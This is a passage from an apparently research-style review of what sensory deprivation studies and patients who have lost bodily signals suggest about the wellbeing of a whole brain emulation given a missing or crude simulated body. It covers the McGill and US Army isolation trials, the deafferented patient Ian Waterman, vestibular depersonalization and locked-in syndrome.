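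A missing signal might be harmful, since the brain might not give it a weight of 0. If the brain treated silence as reliable evidence of a pulse of zero, with a weight of 3, its estimate would fall to 27.5. A mistaken expectation could also persist because there would be no signal to correct it. *Moving from isolation to integration* also describes simulations by Allen and colleagues in which agents with less precise heartbeat signals relied more on their expectations, which distorted their perception of the outside world.

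The safest option is a simulated heart that responds to the brain's commands. If it speeds up to 110 beats per minute as the brain expects, the brain's estimate of its heart rate will be 110, however it weights the expectation against the signal from the heart. This supports the idea that a small program could replace the heart, provided the brain model controls it.

### Evidence for the predictive theory

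Recent experiments support parts of the theory. In *Exposure to false cardiac feedback alters pain perception and anticipatory cardiac frequency*, misleading information about people's heartbeats changed how much pain they felt and how fast their hearts beat before the pain. This fits the claim that expectations shape both perception and the body. However, the sample was too small to test whether people whose heart rates changed more also had a greater change in pain. Participants also still received true signals from their working hearts, which an emulated person with a frozen heartbeat would not.

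*Heartbeat perception is causally linked to frontal delta oscillations* also looked for these predictions in the brain, and found that slow rhythms at the front of the brain were more synchronized when people missed their heartbeats. The researchers suggest that these rhythms carry predictions that dampen the brain's response to each beat. That would help explain why people rarely notice their heartbeats, but the experiment did not observe the predictions directly.

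*Altered Interoceptive Predictive Coding in Functional Neurological Disorders* used a more direct test. Researchers played sounds in time with a person's heartbeat, then left one out and measured the brain's response to the unexpected silence. For comparison, they also played the sounds out of time with the heartbeat. The patients' predictive responses differed from those of healthy people, but this difference can't show whether faulty predictions cause the illness or result from it.

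Measurements of interoception are also open to question. Many studies use the heartbeat-evoked potential, a small electrical response in the brain after each heartbeat. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Heartbeat-evoked potentials reveal interoceptive dysfunction in clinical disorders*, review it as a key marker of interoception and discuss a perception-filtering model as well as predictive coding. *Validating genuine changes in heartbeat-evoked potentials using pseudotrials and surrogate procedures* offers ways to check whether an apparent change in this response is genuine. Other studies ask people to report their heartbeats, but *Interoception predicts mental imagery vividness* notes that critics consider such tasks sensitive to things other than interoception. For example, someone who knows their usual pulse could do well by guessing.

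The link to lasting mental health is more speculative. *Integrative Model for Interoception and Exteroception* (2025) proposes that emotions are stable when the brain gives roughly equal weight to the body and the outside world, and that an imbalance can lead to anxiety or emotional blunting. The paper leaves these predictions for others to test.

None of these experiments compares a frozen bodily signal with a missing one, but researchers may be able to replace the invented weights with measured ones. *Two Routes to Interoceptive Prioritisation* (2026) cites work by Smith and colleagues, who used a heartbeat-perception task to separate the precision people give to the signal from what they already expect. A similar test before a scan might show how much each person relies on their heartbeat.

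## Experiments that removed sensation or movement

Psychologists have done far more experiments on losing signals from outside the body than from inside it. From 1951, they paid or persuaded healthy volunteers to spend hours or days with almost nothing to see, hear or touch.

The experiments used two kinds of deprivation. In sensory deprivation, the volunteer lies in darkness and silence. In perceptual deprivation, light and sound arrive at ordinary strength but without any pattern, usually as a white blur and a steady hum. An emulated person could experience the first if engineers left the senses switched off, or the second if they connected the eyes to a blank screen and the ears to a constant tone.

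### The McGill experiments

Bexton, Heron and Scott of McGill University published the first experiment in 1954 as *Effects of decreased variation in the sensory environment*. They paid 22 male students $20 a day to lie on a comfortable bed in a lit cubicle, with breaks only for meals and the toilet. Translucent goggles let through light but no shapes. Gloves and cardboard cuffs dulled touch, and a U-shaped pillow and the hum of fans masked other sounds.

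Many of the students had looked forward to quiet time for planning essays or research. According to *A qualitative analysis of sensory phenomena induced by perceptual deprivation* (Lloyd, Lewis and colleagues, 2011), many lasted only two or three days. They slept at first, then became bored and restless, sang and whistled to themselves, and grew childish and irritable. They commonly saw things that weren't there, from dots to whole landscapes. Some thought the experimenters were projecting pictures onto the goggles. A few of the false sensations were bodily, such as an electric shock from an imagined doorknob or the feeling that there were "two of me". The images went away if the person did multiplication in their head.

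The students also did worse on tests of verbal fluency, anagrams and arithmetic, though not at repeating strings of digits. Heron (1957), in *The pathology of boredom*, also reported altered brain waves. The McGill group's explanation was that a brain needs variety in its input as well as quantity. Doane (1955), in *Changes in Visual Function with Perceptual Isolation*, proposed that normal perception depends on continual input "of varied pattern", and that without it the brain may produce hallucinations.

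In one of the most dramatic McGill findings, volunteers who took off their goggles reported that walls bulged towards them and that people grew and shrank. Zubek (1972), in *Efectos conductuales y fisiológicos de la privación senso-perceptiva prolongada*, reviewed later experiments from several countries, some as long as 14 days, and found that none had reproduced these distortions. He had no satisfactory explanation, but suspected that an unusual combination of procedures, personalities and motives at McGill was responsible.

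### The US Army trial

The US Army took an interest because of reports that American prisoners of war in Korea had been through something similar. *Experimental Studies of Sensory Deprivation and Social Isolation* (Myers, Murphy and colleagues, 1966) describes the resulting trial, which was much larger than the McGill experiment and had a proper control group. The researchers showed their cubicles to 551 soldiers, and 401 volunteered. They picked 176 of the volunteers at random to spend four days alone in the dark and quiet, and another 176 to live almost normally nearby.

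Each cubicle measured 7 by 9 feet and held a foam-rubber bed, a chemical toilet and a refrigerator stocked with liquid food. The men could move around, but spent nearly all their time on the bed. They could leave whenever they asked, and 65 of them (37 percent) left before the four days ended, mostly on the second or third day. They complained mainly of boredom, restlessness and being unable to sleep any more. The men's estimates of elapsed time partly predicted who would leave. After four hours in the dark, those who later left overestimated the time that had passed by an average of 3.7 hours, compared with 1.1 hours for those who stayed.

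The average man found the experience unpleasant but not terrifying. On a stress scale running from "wonderful" to "scared stiff", the isolated men averaged about 50, between "indifferent" and "timid". The controls averaged about 24, close to "steady". But some of the isolated men had frightening thoughts they couldn't stop, felt that their bodies had changed, or believed that somebody was hiding in the room.

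After about three days, both groups took five spoken tests of thinking. The isolated men did worse than the controls at listing words that begin with a given letter and at repeatedly subtracting seven from 100. They did about as well at mental arithmetic and at a reasoning task about making change, and better at remembering digits. These results are fairly fragile, because among the 68 men who took all five tests, the isolated men still did worse on the first two and better at remembering digits, but these differences were not statistically significant.

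Isolation improved alertness in one test, in which the men had to release a lever when they heard a tone. The tone came 12 times in about 48 minutes, and the isolated men were slow to respond to an average of 3.1 of them, compared with 4.8 for controls in lit rooms and 6.7 for controls in dark ones. The isolated men also became more restless during the test, which led Myers and his team to suspect that they were abnormally alert.

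The isolated men complained of trouble concentrating much more than the controls did. But on the two tests that isolation made harder, the men who complained most got the best scores, perhaps because they were trying hardest. An emulated person's own account might therefore be a poor guide to how well they were thinking.

Hand-eye coordination and reading comprehension were worse for a few hours after release. A standard anxiety questionnaire showed no effect, and only one or two men still felt tense the next day. These results probably understate the harm, because many of the men most affected by isolation had left before the later tests.

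Isolation also made some men easier to persuade. Myers and colleagues found that simple propaganda influenced the less intelligent of the isolated men. Zubek describes a series of similar experiments in which favourable messages about Turks, played over several days of deprivation, improved people's attitudes towards them. At McGill, one-sided talks on ghosts and clairvoyance had left volunteers more inclined to believe in them two weeks later. Of all the deprivation research, these experiments bear most closely on whether an emulated person's values would stay the same. The volunteers did not hold these attitudes dear, but the experiments lasted only days.

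### Hallucinations and expectations

Men saw things in the dark even without any other deprivation. The Army team asked 35 isolated men and 37 controls to lie in the dark for half an hour and describe anything they saw. About a quarter of each group saw nothing. The rest reported between one and 98 sights, and the two men who reported the most were both controls. The sights were about equally complex in the two groups. Afterwards, the isolated men recalled far more sights from the whole four days than the controls did, but they had spent far longer in the dark.

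Whether such sights count as hallucinations depends on the definition. Weinstein and colleagues kept 71 people in sensory deprivation for three days. By Zubek's account, 74 percent said yes when asked whether they had seen things such as lights, spots or familiar objects. Only 23 percent had seen something they couldn't control, and only 2 percent had believed it was real, at least at first. Jack Vernon's group at Princeton and Zubek's own at the University of Manitoba used the strictest kind of definition and found that hallucinations were rare or absent. By that standard, most people who see things during deprivation can still tell that those things aren't real.

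Expectations also affect symptoms. In *The contribution of nondeprivation factors in the production of sensory deprivation effects*, Orne and Scheibe (1964) put two groups of people in the same ordinary, well-lit room, with no sensory deprivation. They first gave one group warnings and a panic button, and told the other it was a control group. The first group showed more of the symptoms that researchers had attributed to deprivation.

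Expectations probably don't explain everything. The Army team put 120 other soldiers in the cubicles for half an hour and asked them to predict how four days there would affect people. They predicted the isolated men's mood quite accurately, but of 23 more specific areas, such as dreams, hunger and worry, they were right about only 5 and predicted the opposite of what happened in 8. The first McGill volunteers hadn't expected the hallucinations they had. And people who know what a deprivation experiment is supposed to do can hardly slow their brain waves on purpose, although Zubek notes that even these vary with how long people expect to be inside.

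### Blank light compared with darkness

Zubek ran deprivation experiments at Manitoba from 1959, in a chamber under a translucent dome. One of his main measures was the alpha rhythm, electrical activity at the back of the brain that repeats about ten times a second in an adult who is awake and relaxed. The rhythm is generally slower when the brain is less aroused.

The rhythm slowed by an average of 1.21 cycles a second after a week of blank light and steady noise, and by 0.85 after a week of darkness and silence. The two conditions differed more in their effects on thinking. The light and noise left people worse at arithmetic, numerical reasoning, verbal fluency, spatial visualization, abstract reasoning and recognizing figures. When Zubek's group gave the same tests to people in darkness and silence, only memory and recognition of nonsense syllables suffered.

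Darkness still did some harm, though. In experiments by Suedfeld and colleagues, people who had spent a day in the dark told stories that were at least a third shorter than before, while a control group's stories stayed the same length. Suedfeld proposed that deprivation damages performance on open-ended tasks but mostly spares well-practised ones with a definite answer. Vernon's group even found that people learned lists by rote faster after two days in the dark. An emulated researcher with too little input might therefore still do sums and recite facts while losing the ability to come up with ideas, and a simple test would not detect the loss.

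Samson (1966) also noticed in the wider literature that monotonous input was worse than none, and suggested two explanations. Sense receptors may fire more on their own in darkness and silence, giving the brain more varied input than a steady blur does. Or people may be more used to the dark. If the first explanation is right, an emulated person without simulated eyes would have no receptors to fire, so engineers would have to add the random firing to reproduce the benefit of darkness.

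Zubek also kept people in blank light and noise for 14 days. Their brain recordings still showed some abnormality 10 days after they came out. The alpha rhythm slowed by between 0.26 and 3.56 cycles a second, depending on the person. Many also lost the motivation to study or do much else afterwards, which lasted from less than a day to eight days. Those whose rhythm had slowed most tended to take longest to recover their motivation, with a rank correlation of 0.67. Apathy that outlasts the deprivation is more worrying than seeing odd lights in the dark, because such a failure of mood would leave an emulated person unwell even after engineers had repaired the input.

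### Keeping still

Deprivation experiments also restrict movement, because people lying in a cubicle have little reason to move. In *Effects of Immobilization*, the 1966 study on which Sandberg and Bostrom relied, Zubek and MacNeill kept people still for a week but let them see and hear normally. The participants' thinking and perception still got worse.

Movement also protected people who had nothing to look at. In another Manitoba experiment, volunteers did physical exercises during a week of blank light and noise. Their alpha rhythm slowed by only 0.60 cycles a second, half the usual amount, and they had almost none of the usual problems with thinking or coordination. But the exercise did not reduce the number who quit, so it seems to have protected their abilities without making the week easier to bear.

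The most severe condition combined a blank environment with total immobility, except at night. It slowed the alpha rhythm further and was the only condition in Zubek's review that damaged depth perception and size constancy, the ability to judge an object's true size at different distances. Blank input and immobility together can therefore do damage that neither did alone. An emulated person with no simulated body or environment would experience both.

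These results give a practical reason to let an emulated person move from the beginning. But exercise combines deciding to move, feeling the limbs respond, and changes in breathing, circulation and hormones, and nobody knows which of these helped. A simulated body that moved on command but sent back no feeling of effort might not provide the same benefit.

### Losing only sight, or losing everything briefly

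People cope fairly well when they lose a single sense for a few days. In *Visual hallucinations during prolonged blindfolding in sighted subjects*, 10 of 13 people hallucinated during five days in a blindfold, generally starting after the first day. They saw anything from spots of light to faces and landscapes, and they knew that what they saw wasn't real. Older patients can have a harder time. Doane cites an 1863 report of at least seven cataract patients, all over 60, who became delirious on the second to fourth night after surgeons bandaged their eyes. All recovered. Illness and surgery may have contributed to their delirium.

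The other senses may even become sharper. After a week in darkness with normal sounds and touch, Zubek's volunteers were better at detecting light pressure, telling sounds apart, smelling, and tasting, and most of these gains lasted for days. Vision seems largely unaffected. Harper (1973), in *Changes in Critical Flicker Frequency During One Week of Binocular Deprivation*, confined 36 male students to a windowless room for a week. A third lived in constant darkness, a third saw only a uniform glow, and a third could see normally. The three groups never differed in how fast a light had to flicker before it looked steady.

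Strange experiences can start within minutes. Lloyd and colleagues had 31 students listen to white noise for half an hour with halved ping-pong balls over their eyes. The students most often heard things, such as running water or a plane taking off. About half also reported odd bodily feelings, including floating, sinking, numbness and, in one case, detachment from the body. Those who reported more sensations overall also moved more and scored higher on a questionnaire measuring proneness to hallucinate. The researchers had told everyone beforehand that such experiences were normal, which may have encouraged them. In another experiment, people hallucinated after only 15 minutes. But Mind Hacks' *Hallucinations in sensory deprivation after 15 minutes* (2009) raises Orne and Scheibe's problem again: the volunteers had a panic button, which may have made them anxious, and anxious people are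 more likely to hallucinate.

Short deprivation can also be pleasant. In a flotation tank, a person lies in warm, very salty water, usually in the dark and quiet. *Examining the short-term anxiolytic and antidepressant effect of Floatation-REST* (Feinstein and colleagues, 2018) reports that anxiety fell in 50 people with anxiety and stress-related disorders after a single one-hour session. The trial did not compare floating with another way of relaxing, so some of the benefit may have come from expecting to feel better. Still, an hour with very little input seems unlikely to be dangerous in itself. People who choose to float know when the session will end, and they return to their normal surroundings afterwards.

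### Which loss did the harm

A volunteer in a typical deprivation chamber loses patterned input, freedom to move, company, and the ability to go anywhere else. In 1969, Zubek, Bayer and Shephard tried to separate the effects of these losses. They confined one group for a week to a small chamber with colourful pictures, books, a radio, a television and visitors. A second group stayed in the same chamber without visitors, and had instrumental music and hundreds of slides instead of the radio and television. They compared both groups with people who lived normally and with people who had spent a week in unpatterned light and noise.

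The loss of pattern did almost all the damage to thinking, while confinement, with or without company, had a negligible effect. But confinement alone accounted for about half of the slowing in the alpha rhythm and the loss of pattern for the rest. Going without visitors added nothing to the slowing. Confinement alone produced many of the strange experiences, including vivid memories, restlessness, inefficient thinking, changes in self-image and something like hallucinations, though the blank environment made them more frequent. Harper, summing up about 20 years of research, likewise concluded that confinement and sensory restriction could produce many of the classic effects, and that social isolation by itself was "relatively unimportant".

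That conclusion holds only for the durations tested, which were mostly a week or less. It doesn't cover months of confinement or solitary imprisonment. The effects of confinement also suggest that a small virtual world could be harmful, because the first group's brain rhythms slowed even though they had good sights and sounds, things to do and people to talk to. The chamber had only 45 square feet of floor, and Zubek wondered whether a bigger room, or just glass walls, would have helped. In a simulation, extra space and a view would take relatively little computation, so there would be no good reason to start an emulated person in a small, closed room.

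How long a person can go without harm depends on what they have lost. Odd sights and sounds can begin within minutes, but they do little damage if the person knows what they are. Some abilities suffer after a day or two, and others improve for a while before they decline. In one experiment, people remembered meaningful material best after 24 hours in the dark, and less well after 36. Lasting apathy appeared after two weeks. These are periods of experienced time. An emulation running ten times as fast as a living brain would experience a day in 2.4 hours, so leaving it without input overnight could put it through several days of deprivation.

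Even the strictest of these experiments left people with a lot of sensory input. In the most severe method, the volunteer wears an opaque mask and floats in a tank of slowly moving water, trying not to move. According to Zubek, the longest anyone could stand this was about eight hours. The volunteer can still feel the water and hear their own breathing and heartbeat. Like the report's other volunteers, they also keep their proprioception and vestibular sense. They can still move an arm if they decide to, and they can end the experiment.

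An emulated brain with no body or environment simulation would have none of this. Its motor commands would have no effect, and it would have no breath or heartbeat to notice. It might fall asleep, as many volunteers did on their first day, but they woke up and then couldn't get back to sleep. No living person has been in that state, so deprivation research can't predict how long an emulated person would tolerate it. The eight hours in the water tank don't show that even the first hour would be safe.

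## Patients who have lost signals from the body

Every volunteer in the deprivation experiments could still feel their own body. Some patients can't, and a few have lived that way for decades.

### Touch and proprioception

Ian Waterman, whom researchers usually call IW, caught a virus in 1971, when he was 19. His immune system apparently reacted by attacking the thick nerve fibres that carry touch and proprioception, and he lost both senses from the neck down. His motor nerves still worked, so he could contract his muscles, but he couldn't sit up, feed himself or turn the pages of a book. He collapsed when he tried to get out of bed, as James Tresilian describes in *Agents and anarchists* (British Psychological Society, 2021).

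He spent 17 months in a rehabilitation centre. According to an article on proprioception in The Conversation, he learned to sit, eat, dress, stand and finally walk by watching each part of his body and thinking about each movement. Forty years later he still had to think about every action. A sneeze could make him fall over, and a head cold sent him to bed. *Motor output variability, deafferentation, and putative deficits in kinesthetic reafference*, which describes one of the many experiments he has taken part in, says that "if he cannot think, he cannot move."

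Tresilian writes that Waterman's body seemed to disappear when he couldn't see it. With his eyes shut, he couldn't tell where his limbs were, however hard he tried. He could still feel pain, heat and cold, though often not in the right place. He also kept some sense of agency. When he saw a limb move, he could tell whether he had moved it or something had pushed it, probably because the brain keeps a copy of its own motor commands.

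His life has still gone fairly well. The neurophysiologist Jonathan Cole, who has worked with him since the 1980s, reports in *Movement without touch* (Oxford University Press, 2016) that Waterman has married three times, breeds rare turkeys, and runs a business that checks hotels, banks and trains for disabled access. In a comment under the article, Waterman called himself "a work in progress, just getting on with life". None of this measures his mood, but it makes a lasting breakdown unlikely.

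Waterman is also the patient who recovered best. Another patient, GL, fell ill at 31 and lost feeling from the mouth down, including her neck. Miall, Kitchen and colleagues report in *Proprioceptive loss and the perception, control and learning of arm movements* (2018) that she gave up walking because it demanded too much of her, and that using a wheelchair left her freer to lead a nearly normal family life. She may need an hour to peel a few potatoes. A third patient, WL, never walked again despite normal muscle strength.

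The neurologist Oliver Sacks described a similar patient, Christina, in "The Disembodied Lady", a chapter of *The Man Who Mistook His Wife for a Hat* (1985). She could hardly stand, and could barely use her hands even when she watched them carefully. Sight helped her much less than it helps Waterman, who regains a sense of his body when he looks at it and can move it roughly as he intends.

An even rarer patient, KS, was born without any feeling in her body. She has a law degree and uses a wheelchair. *Perception of body shape and size without touch or proprioception* (Miall, Afanasyeva and colleagues, 2021) compared her and Waterman with 14 people who had normal sensation. In one test, each person laid a hand under a mirror and guided a cursor to where they thought its knuckles and fingertips were. Those with normal sensation placed the points as if their fingers were 35 to 40 percent of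 their true length. Waterman placed the points more accurately, perhaps because he had spent decades watching his hands. KS, who rarely uses her outer fingers, had to learn their names before she could do the test.

Another test measured how quickly people noticed a target on a screen. People with normal sensation were faster when it appeared near a hand they could see, which suggests that the brain automatically gives extra attention to the space around the body. KS showed the same pattern, but Waterman didn't. The researchers suggest that KS's brain has built an unconscious map of her body from sight, whereas Waterman has only a conscious one. According to UChicago Medicine's *Evidence shows how the human brain may tap into visual cues*, Waterman says he has to work out where his body is when he wakes up each morning, and KS says she doesn't.

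An emulated adult without touch or proprioception would be in Waterman's position, not KS's, because they would have spent decades in a body they could feel.

The loss also seems to loosen the link between a person's point of view and their posture. If someone draws a "b" on your forehead, you will probably read it as a "d", as though looking out at it from inside your head. Arnold, Sarlegna and colleagues (2019), in *Somatosensory Loss Influences the Adoption of Self-Centered Versus Decentered Perspectives*, drew such letters on the heads of Waterman, GL and 20 other people of similar age. Turning their heads to one side often changed how the others read the letters, but overall it didn't significantly change the two patients' readings. The researchers infer that the orientation of the patients' selves doesn't depend on their physical bodies, but that is a lot to conclude from two people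 whose strategies differed. They also cite earlier work which found that GL doesn't notice when someone tilts her by up to 18 degrees forwards or backwards, even though her inner ears work.

*Gesture following deafferentation* found that parts of Waterman's gesturing remained normal although his practical movements did not. He may have had to work at this, since *Impaired embodiment and intersubjectivity* reports that people with severe sensory loss describe having to relearn gesture through sight and attention to look normal and express themselves.

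The main harm from losing these two senses is therefore that posture and movement take up attention. An emulated researcher who had to think about staying upright would have less attention left for research. Engineers could reduce this problem by having software hold the simulated body steady in its chair, which no doctor could do for Waterman. But the person would still depend on sight for every deliberate movement, so a delayed or frozen picture would leave them as helpless as Waterman is when the lights go out.

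### Balance

Patients with inner-ear disorders often report depersonalization and derealization, the feeling that one's surroundings are unreal. *Personality changes in patients with vestibular dysfunction* describes a study in which Yen Pik Sang and colleagues gave a questionnaire on 28 such symptoms to 50 of these patients and 121 healthy people. The patients had more symptoms, and their symptoms were more severe. They felt "spaced out" or not in control of themselves, or as if the ground were shifting under them.

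Sang's team also gave people a caloric test, in which a clinician warms or cools the ear canal so that fluid in the inner ear moves as if the head were turning. Healthy people then reported feelings of unreality that they didn't normally have. The patients mostly recognized the feelings from their illness. This is stronger evidence than the questionnaire alone, because the healthy people had no illness to worry about and the false signal came before the feelings.

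Sang attributes the feelings of unreality to a mismatch between the frame of reference the brain gets from the damaged ear and the signals it gets from the eyes and body. The course of the illness fits this explanation. *Anxiety Changes Depersonalization and Derealization Symptoms in Vestibular Patients* describes patients with sudden damage to one ear, who at first have feelings of unreality and trouble orienting themselves and concentrating. Months later the feelings of unreality have eased, presumably because the brain has learned to correct for the damaged ear.

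But Jáuregui-Renaud and colleagues found the most severe symptoms in patients who had lost function in both ears. These patients are closer to having no balance signal than to having a false one, so their symptoms are a reason not to rely on the predictive theory's suggestion that a missing signal might do less harm than a frozen one. Part of the cause may be that losing the balance signal also disturbs their vision. The inner ear normally helps keep the gaze steady when the head moves, and without that help the world can seem to jolt at every step.

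Anxiety complicates this evidence because a frightened person can feel unreal without any fault in the ear. According to *Role of Inner Ear in Self and Environment Perception*, Toupet and colleagues found that depersonalization and derealization rose with anxiety and depression in 319 patients with chronic dizziness. Their own paper, *Influence of Visual and Vestibular Hypersensitivity on Derealization and Depersonalization*, adds that scores were higher during spells of vertigo, and in people under 60 or with migraine or motion sickness. But anxiety can't easily explain everything. In *Comparing caloric and self-experienced dizziness symptoms*, patients with functional dizziness, which inner ear damage doesn't explain, had comparatively strong feelings of unreality during the caloric test but relatively little anxiety.

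Two experiments that stimulated the sense of balance in people with amputations had opposite results. In *Stimulation of the Semicircular Canals or the Utricles by Clinical Tests*, the share who said that their body felt strange fell from 81 to 53 percent after the caloric test, and from 79 to 58 percent after a spin in a centrifuge chair. The two conditions had only 32 and 33 people. The later experiment, *Vestibular Versus Cochlear Stimulation on the Relief of Phantom Pain*, tested 125 people who had lost fingers. Both kinds of balance stimulation raised their total symptom scores, while a comparison test that stimulated hearing barely changed them. Nobody found the symptoms distressing. The second experiment deserves more weight because it was larger and had a comparison test, but the first suggests that people whose bodies already feel wrong may react differently from healthy people.

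A simulated inner ear would take so little computation that there is hardly any reason to leave it out. Its accuracy and timing matter more, because even a brief error in this one sense can make a healthy person feel unreal.

### The body below the neck

A person whose spinal cord is completely cut at the top of the neck loses more than Waterman did. They can't move or feel anything below the neck, not even pain, and their brain loses much of its control over the organs. *Synchrony in neural and visceral systems*, a theoretical paper about consciousness, points out that people with this injury still see, hear, think and feel emotions.

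Less severe injuries also affect the inside of the body. *Rebuilding Body–Brain Interaction from the Vagal Network in Spinal Cord Injuries* lists trouble with breathing, digestion and body temperature, and a "deaf sensation" in the abdomen. *The role of arousal and motivation in emotional conflict resolution* explains that spinal cord damage at or above the middle of the chest cuts the brain's connection to nerves that prepare the body for action. Blood pressure is then usually low but sometimes shoots up uncontrollably.

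If emotions depend on feedback from the body, these patients should feel less. Pistoia and colleagues tested this by comparing people with complete spinal injuries to healthy people. According to a commentary by Lucci, Sablone and Nista (2016) on *Contribution of Interoceptive Information to Emotional Processing*, the injured people recognized emotions in faces as well as the healthy people did, but had difficulty judging their own emotional response to frightening and anger-provoking scenes. *Chronic Pain Modulates Empathic Responses in People with Spinal Cord Injury* describes a related finding by Guadagni and colleagues that people with spinal injuries tended to work out what others felt by reasoning instead of by sharing the feeling.

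Losing signals from the body seems to weaken part of emotion rather than remove it, perhaps especially for fear and anger. Chronic pain, medication and the upheaval of becoming disabled could also contribute. These patients still have the vagus nerve, which carries signals from the heart and gut, so an emulated person with no such signals might lose more than they did. Such a person might read a colleague's angry face correctly but underrate how alarming a situation was, and a test of emotion recognition would not detect the problem.

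### Locked-in syndrome

People with locked-in syndrome are conscious but almost completely paralysed, usually after damage to the brainstem. Many can move only their eyes, and they communicate by blinking or looking at letters. The damage often leaves sight, hearing and touch largely intact. The equivalent for an emulation would be a simulated body that still sends signals to the brain but hardly responds to its commands.

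Many of these patients nevertheless say they are happy. *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation* describes a 2011 survey by Bruno and colleagues, who analysed answers from 65 patients. 72 percent said they were happy, and 82 percent were satisfied with their personal relationships. But only 21 percent spent most of the day on activities they considered important, and 40 percent were dissatisfied with their part in social life. 58 percent said they would not want doctors to resuscitate them after a cardiac arrest, and 7 percent wished for euthanasia.

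The 72 percent figure covers only the people who answered, so it could be far from the true share. Someone who is deeply depressed, or whose carers have no time to spell out answers letter by letter, is less likely to return a questionnaire. If half the people who received such a survey answered it, and 72 percent of those were happy, the true share could be anywhere from 36 percent, if everyone who didn't answer was unhappy, to 86 percent, if they were all happy.

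In a longer study, *Quality of life in patients with locked-in syndrome*, Rousseau, Baumstarck and colleagues (2015) surveyed 39 patients in 2007 and again in 2013. Nearly three quarters reported that their quality of life was stable or had improved, and how disabled they were in 2007 did not predict how they felt in 2013. This study has a similar weakness, because it leaves out anyone who died between the two surveys, including anyone who died after refusing treatment.

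Even so, the surveys count against the common assumption that such a life must be unbearable. Yoshiki, Morimoto and Urayama (2023) note in their review, *Understanding the Psychological Well-being of Patients With Locked-in Syndrome*, that patients rate their quality of life higher than relatives and carers expect. There is also some evidence from people who reached the condition by another route. For *An observational study on quality of life and preferences to sustain life*, Kuzma-Kozakiewicz, Andersen and colleagues (2019) interviewed 19 people gradually paralysed by the motor neurone disease ALS, and treated well-being as a measure of how far each person had adapted. In one of the study's questionnaires, people rate the present against the best and worst times of their own lives, which is close to the comparison an emulated person would need to make.

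However, a patient's standards can change after the injury. *Well-Being After Severe Brain Injury* argues that how people judge their lives can differ from how they feel from moment to moment. Someone might think their life is going badly and still enjoy most of their day. Bruno's patients may be an example, since most called themselves happy while few spent their days on what they thought important. An emulated person with a text channel and no working body could likewise be happy while doing little they thought important. They would pass a test of mood, but perhaps not a test of whether life still felt worth continuing.

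### Adjustments of the heart and blood vessels

Pure autonomic failure, in which the nerves that adjust the organs degenerate, is the closest natural case to a heartbeat fixed at one rate. When a healthy person stands up, these nerves tighten the blood vessels and speed up the heart. In these patients they don't, so blood pressure drops and the patient may faint. Their heart rate also hardly responds to effort or fright.

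*Relationships Between Cardiovascular Autonomic Profile and Work Ability* examined 11 patients, aged 57 on average, who still had jobs. People with severe confusion or a complete loss of motivation could hardly hold a job, so a heart that barely responds doesn't inevitably cause either. But the researchers chose only people who were working, and they studied fainting and fitness for work rather than emotion, so their results can't show whether fear or excitement had become duller.

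*Potential Interactions between the Autonomic Nervous System and Higher Level Functions* reports that patients with the disease do worse on cognitive tests when their blood pressure falls sharply. A brain works badly when it gets too little blood, but an emulation would have this problem only if engineers chose to model its circulation.

### Cortex cut off from the rest of the brain

A few children with severe epilepsy have lost nearly all input to a large part of the brain. In an operation called hemispherotomy, surgeons cut the connections of the diseased cortex, often an entire hemisphere, and leave the tissue in place with its blood supply. The child goes on living with the other hemisphere. The isolated cortex receives nothing from the eyes, ears or body, though in some cases a connection for smell remains.

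Colombo, Favaro and colleagues (2025), in *Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex*, examined brain-wave recordings from 10 of these children, taken while they were awake, before the operation and about 7 to 35 months after it. Surgeons disconnected a whole hemisphere in seven of the children and a large region at the back of one hemisphere in the other three.

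The team measured how quickly the strength of the brain waves falls as their frequency rises. The relationship is roughly

power = constant × frequency^exponent

and the exponent is negative. If it is −1, waves at 20 cycles a second have a twentieth of the power of waves at one cycle a second. If it is −2, they have a four-hundredth. A more negative exponent therefore means that slow waves dominate, as they do in deep sleep and under anaesthesia.

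After the operation, the exponent became more negative in the isolated cortex of all 10 children. The values fell between those of the two deepest stages of non-dreaming sleep, as recorded in 44 healthy children during naps. The other hemisphere still looked awake, although it too had lost its connections to the opposite side. Colombo and colleagues therefore conclude that the slowing comes mainly from losing input from deeper structures, such as the thalamus and brainstem, and not from losing contact with other cortex. Unlike sleeping cortex, the isolated cortex lacked spindles, short bursts of faster waves that depend on the thalamus, and its slow waves were smaller and longer.

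It is uncertain whether the isolated cortex has experiences. Two earlier brain-scanning studies found that it keeps organized networks, including one that is active in daydreaming, and the second raised the possibility of an "island of awareness". But those networks also persist under anaesthesia. Colombo and colleagues think that awareness is probably absent or reduced, but they warn that brain waves alone aren't enough to be sure. They cite a survey in which people reported some experience in about 30 percent of cases of the deepest sleep.

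A whole brain emulation would include the thalamus and brainstem, whose signals keep the cortex awake, so this finding doesn't imply that an emulated brain with no body would fall asleep. Nobody knows how well a brainstem would keep the cortex awake if it received nothing from a body, and these children can't show it, because the brainstem still serves their other hemisphere. The finding applies more directly to emulating only the cortex to save computing power. Without the right signals from the thalamus and brainstem, even healthy cortex might settle into slow waves and stay there.

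### Combinations nobody has lived with

People can tolerate large losses, at least if something else takes over. Waterman uses sight. Locked-in patients can't move, but most can see, hear and feel, and other people act for them. The substitution can be hard to detect. Miall, Kitchen and colleagues asked Waterman, GL and WL to reach for a target while a robot arm pushed their hand sideways. All three learned to correct for the push when they could see a cursor showing where their hand was. Without it, they could still sometimes tell which way the robot was pushing. In a further test, healthy people could judge the direction from small movements of a person's head about as well as the patients had, so the patients may have been sensing the push through their inner ears.

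No patient in these studies had lost sight, touch, proprioception and balance together. KS comes closest to lacking a felt body, but she sees, hears and has working inner ears. No one has described what it is like to be completely paralysed and also feel nothing from the skin, muscles, heart or gut. The isolated cortex has lost nearly all of these signals and others too, but it cannot report anything.

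An emulated person would also have less time to adjust. Locked-in patients with ALS lose movement gradually, and Waterman, whose loss was sudden, needed 17 months of full-time practice. A scan would replace every signal at once, and running the emulation faster would not make the practice feel shorter. Even if the emulation were accurate enough for the person to think, they would improve only if it also reproduced the slow changes in synapses by which a brain learns.

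Most of these patients have lost a signal, whereas an emulated person with a crude body simulation would more likely receive slightly wrong signals. Of these patients, those with damage to one inner ear are the closest comparison, and they often feel unreal. Their brains can usually correct for the faulty signal within months, but they have other, reliable senses to check it against, which an emulated person might lack.

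## Clinical evidence on depersonalization and what a poor simulated body might cause

The feeling of unreality that patients with inner-ear damage often describe also occurs on its own, as a psychiatric illness called depersonalization-derealization disorder. People with the disorder describe watching their life from outside, moving like a robot, or seeing the world through fog or a glass wall. Objects may look flat or the wrong size, and familiar voices may sound remote. One item on a standard questionnaire is about having to "touch myself to make sure that I have a body".

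### Symptoms and course

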